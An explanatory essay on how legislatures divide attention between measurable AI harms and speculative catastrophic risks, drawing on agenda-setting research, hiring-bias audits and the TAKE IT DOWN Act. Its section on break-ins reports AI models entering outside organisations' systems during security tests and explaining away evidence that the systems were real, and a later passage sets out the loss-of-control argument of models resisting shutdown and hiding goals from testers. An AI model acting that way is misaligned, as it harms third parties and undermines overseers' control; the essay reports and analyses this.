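# How legislatures divide their attention between measurable and speculative AI risks

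## How a legislature spends its time

Legislators always have more proposals than they have time to consider, so they must choose which few subjects get legislative attention, meaning hearings, drafting, committee work and floor time. Artificial intelligence recently became one of the subjects competing for that attention, and it raises several quite different concerns. Fake intimate images of real people already have victims, while a catastrophe caused by a system that its makers cannot control is a forecast. Addressing either one takes time from the same limited supply.

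A near-term harm is one that current AI systems cause or could soon cause. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass casualties, damage on a comparable scale, or a lasting loss of human control. Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so a frontier model this year may not be one next year.

### Where most bills stop

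The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate. A new Congress begins every two years, and bills that have not become law by then lapse. Any member may introduce a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), the Speaker of the House then refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it. A committee's jurisdiction is the set of subjects on which it may receive and rewrite bills. The Senate nearly always sends the whole bill to the committee whose subject predominates. A drafter who shifts a bill's emphasis from consumer protection to national security can therefore change which members decide whether it advances.

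The committee's chair chooses which bills to take up. The committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses make short statements and answer questions, although a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, a meeting at which members propose and vote on changes and can replace the entire text. It ends when a majority votes to send the bill to the full chamber, which is called reporting it. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win that vote.

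A bill reported by a committee may still get no floor time. In the House, majority party leaders usually decide which bills get it. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure, "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For other bills, the Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine seats and the minority four, sets the terms of debate. In the Senate, opponents can hold up a bill (a filibuster) until senators vote to limit debate, which usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but this seldom happens.

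The 118th Congress, the latest to have finished, ran from January 2023 to January 2025. The Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026) together count 16,202 bills introduced, plus 352 joint resolutions, most of which can become law in the same way. Committees reported 1,378 of those bills to their own chamber, about one in twelve. The National Archives list 34 laws for the first year and, in *118th Congress*, 240 for the second. The total of 274 is roughly one law for every sixty measures introduced. So most bills stop in committee, usually because a chair never schedules them rather than because members vote them down.

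Floor time is just as scarce. The House sat for about 1,253 hours over those two years. If it had divided that time equally among the bills its members introduced, each bill would have had seven minutes.

Some bills pass within days. A bill to declassify intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 passed the Senate on the day it was introduced, 1 March 2023, and the House nine days later, with no committee stage in either chamber. Others fail on their own and are later added to a larger bill. Members often attach measures to must-pass bills, which the legislature cannot let fail, such as a budget or the annual defence bill. The defence bill alone filled 794 of the 3,236 pages of law that Congress enacted in 2024. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* describes this bundling as a habit that lawmakers have formed over several decades. Senate rules make it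 easier because they generally allow amendments on unrelated subjects, which House rules normally forbid. Attaching a measure may be the only way to pass it if its sponsor cannot get floor time, though fewer members probably read it before they vote.

Over 60% of the 118th Congress's laws came in roughly its last eleven weeks. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) counted only 106 by late October 2024, and the final total was 274. The article also reports that an average Congress in the 1950s passed about 828 bills.

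### Who controls the timetable

In Congress, committee chairs decide what gets worked on, and party leaders decide what reaches the floor. A single senator can slow things down by refusing unanimous consent, which the Senate relies on for most of its scheduling.

Parliaments on the British model, often called Westminster parliaments, give much more of this power to the government. In Britain the government announces its bills for the coming session, which lasts about a year, in the King's Speech. It also proposes the sitting calendar, according to the *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024) from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, and a minister announces each week's business the week before. Russell and Gover's *Taking Back Control* traces the arrangement to Standing Order No. 14, under which "government business shall have precedence at every sitting". Members can complain about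 the announced business but cannot change it.

Some Commons time is outside the British government's control. Opposition parties get 20 days a session, according to the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, and backbenchers choose the business on another 35. Bills from individual members get 13 Fridays. A government bill that has not passed when the session ends falls unless the House has agreed to carry it over. According to the Institute for Government's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?*, the British government has more control over the timetable than governments in many other legislatures have. In practice, somebody who wants a British law on AI has to persuade ministers first, whereas in Washington they may need to persuade a committee chair.

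In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law in nearly all cases. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, must then agree on one text. One parliamentary committee takes the lead and names a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission do most of the bargaining in informal meetings called trilogues.

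*Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 term. Of 415 legislative files, 118 needed none, and the rest averaged a little over three each. Parliament and the Council settled 86% of proposals at first reading, the earliest possible stage. The full Parliament can object when a committee decides to open talks, but members challenged only 20 of 187 committee mandates, and every challenge failed. Once negotiators have a deal, any amendment from the floor would reopen it. The choice of rapporteur and the committee's mandate therefore matter more than the final debate, at least for ordinary files.

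### Attention is not agreement, money or law

Members can spend months on a subject and pass nothing, and they can agree on something without giving it any time. Of the 48 laws with an approval date of 4 January 2025 on the National Archives list, 26 named a post office. Those bills had wide agreement and received nearly no attention, so counting laws would greatly overstate the priority Congress gives to post offices. Funding is also separate from attention, because a programme can go on receiving money for years after members last debated it.

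Researchers measure a legislature's attention by counting things that use up its time, though no single measure is good enough alone. The Policy Agendas Project, a set of databases on US politics, sorts hearings, laws and other records into a single set of subject categories, so researchers can compare hearings on crime with laws on crime year by year.

Bills take little effort to introduce. Representative Andy Biggs introduced 521 funding bills on one day in March 2023, about 3% of that Congress's total, and none went any further. Hearings seem a better guide to what a committee takes seriously, because a chair has to give up a slot for each one, but members also hold them to get a subject into the press. Counting pages of law gives less weight to minor acts, such as those naming post offices, but lets one enormous defence bill dominate the year. Counts of speeches cover what happens on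 the floor but miss trilogues, the EU's closed negotiations between institutions. An EU court noted, in a case that Del Monte cites, that detailed and uniform minutes of trilogues do not exist. A rise in all of these measures together is much stronger evidence of growing attention than a rise in one.

### The theory of limited attention

The standard account of why attention shifts as it does starts from the American social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people decide with limited time, information and mental capacity. A person can attend consciously to only one thing at a time. Organisations escape this limit partly by dividing the work. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policymaking on Simon's idea in the early 1990s, and a chapter in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006)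 sets it out in full.

Small communities of specialists handle most subjects most of the time. Each is made up of the members of a subcommittee, the officials of an agency, and the lobbyists who follow both. Congress alone has more than two hundred committees and subcommittees, according to the Office of Rep. Scalise's *Legislative Process*, so thousands of subjects can move forward in parallel by small adjustments. Congress as a whole and the president can take up only one or a few high-profile subjects at a time, and large changes tend to happen when they do.

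The result is a pattern of long, nearly stable periods broken by sudden bursts of change, which Baumgartner and Jones named punctuated equilibrium after a theory in palaeontology. In the stable periods, resistance offsets pressure for change. During a burst, press coverage prompts hearings, which prompt more coverage, and people who had left the subject to specialists get involved.

Baumgartner and colleagues use crime in the United States as their example. Before the late 1960s the federal government did little about it. Then press coverage, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings all rose together, while riots spread through major cities. Congress passed a large crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards, press coverage, public concern and hearings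 stopped moving together. Baumgartner and colleagues think the three were too intertwined to tell which came first.

In the US, a state legislature can sometimes act on a problem when Congress does not, and vice versa. Preemption, a national law's power to displace state laws on the same subject, can remove the state option. Congress may set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it may forbid states to legislate on the subject at all. If it forbids them and the national law contains little of substance, there may be no legislature working on the subject.

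Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, tested whether the pattern holds outside the United States, using several decades of records from the United States, Belgium and Denmark. If governments responded to each problem in proportion to its severity, the changes in their activity, taken across all subjects, should form a bell curve. This is because thousands of largely unrelated problems get a little better or worse every year, and the averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve (the central limit theorem). The test is the distribution's kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve scores 3, and a higher score means more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than in a bell curve.

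Kurtosis was well above the bell curve's value in every series examined. Within each country, it also rose with the difficulty of reaching a decision, from the early stages of the process through to budgets and statutes. The proposed explanation is friction. Rules that make action hard hold back the response while pressure builds, and then the response comes all at once, as in an earthquake. A hearing needs little more than a willing chair, while a statute needs two chambers and a president, so one would expect hearings to follow public worry fairly closely and laws to follow it late and in jumps.

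This theory does not predict when the next burst will come or which subject it will involve. The trigger may be one event too large to ignore or a series of small ones that add up. A subject must reach the agenda before a major change can happen, but opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage. The bell-curve argument applies only to a government's whole agenda over many years, and Baumgartner and colleagues rule out using it for short series or a single policy area, so it cannot predict how AI in particular will fare. The theory also does not imply that neglected subjects are minor, and Baumgartner and colleagues say that no agreed standard exists for the severity of social problems.

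The theory also does not imply that every hour spent on one AI risk is an hour lost to another. Two committees can hold hearings on fake images and on frontier models in the same week without taking time from each other. The conflict is sharper on the Senate floor, where forcing a vote on one contested bill can use up days that would otherwise be available for another.

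## What makes a risk measurable or speculative

A risk is measurable if people can estimate its frequency and size from recorded cases. It is speculative if few or no cases are on record, so that its likelihood has to be judged from argument, models or expert opinion. A speculative risk can still be real, as the danger of a meltdown at a nuclear plant was before plants had run for long enough to have accidents. Supporters of rival AI bills often argue about which risk is real, with one side pointing to harms that people can count and calling the other side's worry speculative.

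The labels "measurable" and "speculative" combine three separate questions: whether the harm has already happened, whether anyone can count the cases, and whether anyone can estimate the probability of more. A harm can occur in thousands of offices without anyone being able to count the cases. A single recorded case proves that a harm can happen but gives almost no idea how often it will happen again. People can sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. For example, if each of a plane's two engines fails once in 100,000 flights, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same flight about once in ten billion flights. The probability is much higher if a shared cause, such as bad fuel, can stop both engines.

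### Knight's distinction

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can know the odds, either from the structure of the thing, as with a fair die, or from a long record of similar cases, as with house fires. In one of his examples, a champagne producer who knows roughly what share of bottles will burst in the cellar can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others to be grouped with them, where people have only their judgment to go on.

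By Knight's standard, a "speculative risk" is not a risk at all, though most people use the word more loosely. Many statisticians also reject his distinction between risk and uncertainty, because anyone can name the odds at which they would bet. People have long disputed whether such numbers should guide policy. Knight's idea of a group of similar cases is useful for AI. AI systems change so quickly that a rate measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's, so even a well-counted AI harm is partly uncertain in Knight's sense.

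### The objection to the word "speculative"

Some researchers who work on catastrophic risks dislike the word "speculative" because in ordinary speech it suggests an idle guess. A legislator who hears that a risk is speculative may conclude that it is unlikely, when the word means only that nobody has a rate for it. Legislators can also use the word to put off a subject without discussing the evidence. "Measurable" is misleading too, because it suggests that somebody has already measured the risk.

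In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use the word "speculative" for theoretical work on keeping advanced systems in line with human interests, but they object to separating such work from research on present harms. In their view, AI safety should cover every harm from AI, because some of the feared catastrophes are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training text. This seems a good argument against splitting researchers into two camps, but it does less to show how much anyone knows about the likelihood of each harm. Researchers can count hateful outputs by the thousand, but the shared cause doesn't give them a rate for successful bombings.

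A harm may also look speculative partly because nobody has built the tools to detect it. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) suggest that AI developers and researchers favour "tangible" harms, which appear in a piece of text or an image that somebody can flag. Loss of skill through over-reliance on chatbots, and addiction to them, are harder to spot early. Their keyword search of the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 found 10 on cognitive and mental health threats, though such a search will miss some papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard also admit that their explanation rests heavily on their own perception.

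### Fake intimate images

Fake intimate images come closest to being a clearly measurable risk. People have already been harmed, and each case involves a file showing an identifiable person who did not consent. Platforms can count the files they remove, police can count complaints, and researchers can ask a random sample of people whether anyone has made such an image of them.

These counts will not agree. One victim may appear in hundreds of files but make one complaint, or none. People may never find out that an image of them is circulating in a private group, so a survey gives a minimum. The rate can also jump when someone releases an app that makes the images easier to produce. But the uncertainty is about the size of the number, and better surveys would reduce it.

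### Biased hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants, and a tool that learns from past hiring decisions may repeat their bias. The usual test for such bias in the United States is the four-fifths rule, part of guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.67. Because that is below four-fifths, or 0.8, federal agencies would generally regard it as evidence of "adverse impact" on women, whatever the employer intended. If the employer had selected 48 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which is not below the threshold.

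The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adds qualifications in the official text, EEOC (2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If the employer had selected 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.67. But if every applicant had an even chance of selection regardless of sex, a gap at least that wide would occur about half the time. With 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women selected, it would occur about six times in a thousand. A low ratio is a reason to investigate but does not prove discrimination.

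New York City tried to make such ratios public through Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report ratios by race and sex, but the law sets no pass mark.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit results and notices to applicants. The students searched in late 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices. The sample was drawn from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

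Wright and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether this is mass law-breaking, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two firms with identical software can therefore have different duties. A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt, or has an audit but has not published it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate what share fail to, because they do not know how many the law covers.

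The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. But employers have a motive to publish only the good ones, because a poor ratio is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers withheld poor results, but several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

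Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found worse results in a larger collection. *Auditing the Audits* covers all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from Wright and colleagues' result than it appears to, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while an audit with dozens of ratios falls into the 53% if just one is low.

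Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left those people out of the ratios. The employer in the earlier example selected 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.8. Suppose another 50 applicants never stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 48 out of 150 and the ratio would drop to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.09. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that as many as 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That worst case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

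Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and in a few cases auditors generated the scores at random.

New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law did not fill the gap. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to an IT firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city received two complaints in two years, but complaints are a poor measure of bias because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them or how it scored others.

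Federal officials are meanwhile withdrawing some of the tools for measuring bias. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law, though its opinion does not bind courts. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that in October the EEOC sent the White House a rule for review that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts. A July proposal (EEOC, 2026) would also end the workforce demographic reports that employers file with the agency. Together with a further proposal on record-keeping, these changes could remove the main federal requirement to collect data on applicants' race and sex, which would make hiring bias harder to measure without reducing it.

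### Break-ins by AI systems

Until recently, the risk that an AI system would break into a real organisation's computers while completing a task was studied mostly through forecasts and laboratory tests. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

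CNN reported a similar case at Meta (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported one at Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

The answer to "has it happened?" therefore changed from no to yes within a few weeks. The number of cases is less settled. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search from about 141,000 test runs to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed anything.

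Estimating a probability is harder still. Six of the 141,006 runs in the first search led to a break-in, or one in about 23,500. But testers had told those models to attack something, with the usual safeguards off and the network set up wrongly, so the figure is nearly useless for estimating the risk when ordinary customers use the models. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the scenarios as a simulation, the model from the original incident was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the 30% would apply to a real network.

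### What incident databases count

Several organisations try to collect reports of AI harms. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, works mainly from press reports. Anyone can submit a report. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group all reports of the same event under one number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news stories about AI harms.

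Both methods depend on somebody having published the story. An applicant whom biased software turned away usually has nothing to report, and a victim of fake images may have good reasons to stay silent. The entries also differ enormously in size. A hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of people and a chatbot that gave one customer bad advice could each count as one incident. A rise in the yearly total may come from more harm, wider use of AI, more journalists covering the subject or more volunteers sending in links. Air accident rates are far more informative because operators must report accidents and the authorities know roughly how many hours planes fly, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for AI use.

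The break-ins show how much an incident count can depend on how well companies search. At the start of July 2026 nobody, including Anthropic, could have listed any of Anthropic's four incidents, although one was six months old. The known total rose to three because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and then to four because the search improved. A company that never searches has nothing to disclose, so it looks safer than one that searches and finds incidents.

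Editors also have to decide what counts as an incident. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a separate test in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access. The model took unauthorised actions online, but the institute found no real-world harm. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "hazard" for those that plausibly could have, so an event may be counted in one total but not another. Assessments of the cause can also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real.

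The databases supply named cases and good evidence that a kind of harm occurs, but they are poor evidence of which kinds are more common.

### Loss of control over an advanced system

Nobody has recorded a case of people permanently losing control of an advanced AI system. Anthropic investigated break-ins by its models and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate. By Anthropic's account, the incidents are recorded break-ins, not small-scale losses of control.

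The case for worrying therefore rests on an argument, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise, that more capable systems will pursue longer-range goals with less supervision. Some of those goals, the argument continues, will probably conflict with what people want, partly because more resources are useful for almost any goal. There is evidence for some of these steps. In experiments, systems sometimes learn to pursue a flawed version of the objective their designers intended, and researchers can count how often this happens. The break-ins suggest that a model may also continue a task despite signs that it is doing real damage.

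Other steps have no such evidence, above all whether a system could keep control against people trying to shut it down. The engine calculation does not apply here either, because it requires a failure rate for every part and failures that are unrelated. These failures could easily be related, since a flaw that hides a dangerous goal from testers might also hide it from supervisors. Forecasters publish widely differing probabilities for the whole chain, but they have no past cases to check them against.

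## How an AI risk gets a hearing, a bill and a vote

A committee chair can call a hearing on a risk that nobody has measured and ignore one that researchers have counted carefully. Often an accident, a constituent's letter, a company's lobbyists, a poll or an election prompts the committee to act. Political scientists have studied these outside pressures since the 1980s, mostly in the United States and often using natural disasters and industrial accidents. Their work helps explain why Congress passed a law on fake intimate images less than a year after senators first proposed it, while a much louder alarm about uncontrollable AI, in September 2026, had produced no federal law by early December.

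### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon proposed that a subject reaches a government's agenda when three separate processes coincide. People come to see a condition as a problem the government should solve, specialists work out proposals, and politics shifts through elections, campaigning and changes in the public mood. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains that Kingdon called the brief period when these processes line up a "policy window" and the people who take advantage of it "policy entrepreneurs". An entrepreneur who already has a workable text is much better placed than one who starts drafting after the window opens.

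According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Kingdon thought a condition could become a recognised problem when statistics changed or an evaluation found that an existing programme was failing. Such evidence is often not enough, and the extra push may come from a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Only a measurable risk has statistics that can change, so people who worry about a speculative one have to rely on events, symbols and warnings.

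Kingdon called such a crisis a focusing event. The political scientist Thomas Birkland later defined the term more strictly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or reveal possible future harm, to a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand whether one will have much effect.

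Many events that draw public attention to a problem do not change the law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings draw intense attention and seldom change the law, because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, add that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change, which tends to open after people have encountered the same problem several times.

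Slow disasters don't fit the definition of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not one, because it was not sudden, surprising to experts or confined to one place, even though it had a profound effect on Congress's agenda. Some near-term AI harms, such as the gradual loss of skill through over-reliance on chatbots, may not fit the definition either, and they would lack the death toll that drew attention to the pandemic.

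The conditions that get an issue attention can also differ from those that get a law passed. Signé describes a 2015 model by Herweg and colleagues with two windows: an agenda window, in which an issue becomes a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal is either passed into law or not. Vetoes and party numbers matter far more in the decision window.

### Complaints as fire alarms

Legislators also hear of trouble from the people it affects. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to supervise federal agencies. In a "police patrol", a committee on its own initiative examines samples of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", Congress makes it easy for outsiders to complain and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, so a lack of patrols does not prove neglect. MacDonald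 and McGrath (2016) point out that answering an alarm also lets committee chairs look good to interest groups and constituents.

The theory concerns agencies, but it also applies to AI products if people know that a product has harmed them. A girl whose classmates share a fake nude image of her will usually find out. Job applicants usually don't learn that software rejected them, which helps explain why New York City received so few complaints under its AI hiring law.

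Nobody has yet suffered a catastrophe caused by an uncontrollable AI system, so there are no victims to complain. The nearest substitute is a warning from an insider, which legislators must decide whether to believe. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) discusses a model by McCubbins and Arthur Lupia in which a report is more credible if it took money or effort to make, if its author would be penalized for lying, or if its author is known to want what Congress wants. Bawn adds that the groups with most to gain or lose from a regulation usually hold more extreme views than legislators do. On AI, Congress hears from companies that would bear the cost of safety rules and from campaigners who want development to stop, and it may reasonably discount both.

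### Stories, expert evidence and party

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested whether American state legislators engage more with stories about AI than with expert information. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff sent more than 7,300 legislative offices one of six emails, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, some gave neutral expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links, registered or attended.

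Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the control group and expert information raised it by 28%, but Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic emails also did equally well. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states with less experience with AI policy.

One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Another was about growing competition between the United States and China, which is largely about the future. So a story can hold a legislator's attention without a victim, and a speculative risk can have a story too. But clicking takes almost no effort, and the experiment cannot show that stories change votes. It also took place a year before ChatGPT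 appeared, when few legislators had firm opinions about AI.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey that followed the same email campaign. The 129 legislators who answered, about 2% of those invited, came from 44 states and were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Only about 43 of them were Democrats. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. At least 70% in each party saw social and ethical risks as a major concern. They differed more over methods, as 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation.

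Jacobson and colleagues also studied four sets of debates over state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, supporters of a bill on software that scores defendants awaiting trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. A witness for the state's criminal defence lawyers replied that unfair bail was a real problem, while biased software was "a theoretical potential problem". The sponsor then argued for transparency instead, and legislators dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. In Colorado, a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but a bill restricting facial recognition drew Republican support the next year, after six academics testified in favour of it.

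Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI problems win bipartisan support more easily when they look new than when they revive an old dispute, such as the one over racial justice. By that reasoning, loss of control over an advanced system should have an advantage over hiring bias, because neither party has a long-held position on it. That advantage may not last, because they found that bipartisan work was already becoming harder as lobbying became better organised and proposals stricter. They studied only bills that passed, so they missed any that party conflict blocked.

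### What voters reward

Members of Congress who want to be re-elected have to consider what voters will notice. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied this using federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They examined how the vote for the president's party changed with spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so a county that always votes the same way does not distort the result.

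When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when the sitting president could most easily take credit.

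Yet preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. Disaster damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on preparedness, about $6.7 million, cut later damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Protection lasts longer than that, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. After adjusting for both, they estimate a total saving of about $15 per dollar. This is an average over past projects, and the next project might save less.

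Federal spending nevertheless moved towards relief. The government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief in the cycle before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents in the cycle before 2004. Counties that had given the president's party more votes also received more relief.

Healy and Malhotra offer several possible reasons for the voters' behaviour. The most relevant to AI seems to be that people can see a relief payment but not the damage that a flood wall prevented. Voters may also be sensible to withhold credit for a prevention project when they can't tell whether it works. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a page from the 2035 Initiative based on a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, is more hopeful. It reports that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, and that legislators still prefer relief because they misread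 their constituents. Both findings could be true, since people may approve of preparedness in a survey without changing their vote over it.

Healy and Malhotra measured votes for presidents' parties, so their result may not apply to members of Congress. The comparison with AI is even looser. Floods happen often enough for researchers to work out what prevention saves, but nobody could do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, so a legislator who helped prevent one would have no figure to show voters.

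### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of them. They got little help from social media platforms or their schools. Berry's mother contacted the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and his staff drafted a bill. Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024 (The 19th, 2025). Both girls testified at a Senate hearing in Texas and spent hours talking to congressional offices and reporters, according to *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025).

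Hardly anyone in Congress opposed protecting people from such images, but the bill still did not get floor time in both chambers. The Senate passed it, and in December 2024 lawmakers added it to a bipartisan spending deal. That deal collapsed when Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged members to reject it, and the Congress ended without a House vote on the bill.

Cruz then became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, and reintroduced it in January 2025. On 13 February the Senate took it out of the committee by unanimous consent and passed it the same day, as FastDemocracy's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) records. In March the First Lady, Melania Trump, appeared with Berry and Mani to campaign for it. A Cruz spokesperson told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is getting priority and floor time, and that Melania Trump's support brought both in the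 House. The House passed the bill under its fast procedure by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The victims' stories prompted the bill, but companies influenced its contents. Cruz's staff worked to win the companies' support, and Snapchat and Meta backed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told Chow that companies accepted it largely because it did not change Section 230, which protects platforms from civil suits over what their users post. The bill relies instead on the power of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to act against unfair and deceptive business practices.

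The act makes it a crime to publish such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate that it could suppress lawful speech, and critics said people could use complaints to get almost anything removed. Democrats doubted that a weakened FTC could keep up with the work. Because the House used its fast procedure, members who shared these doubts could only vote for or against the text.

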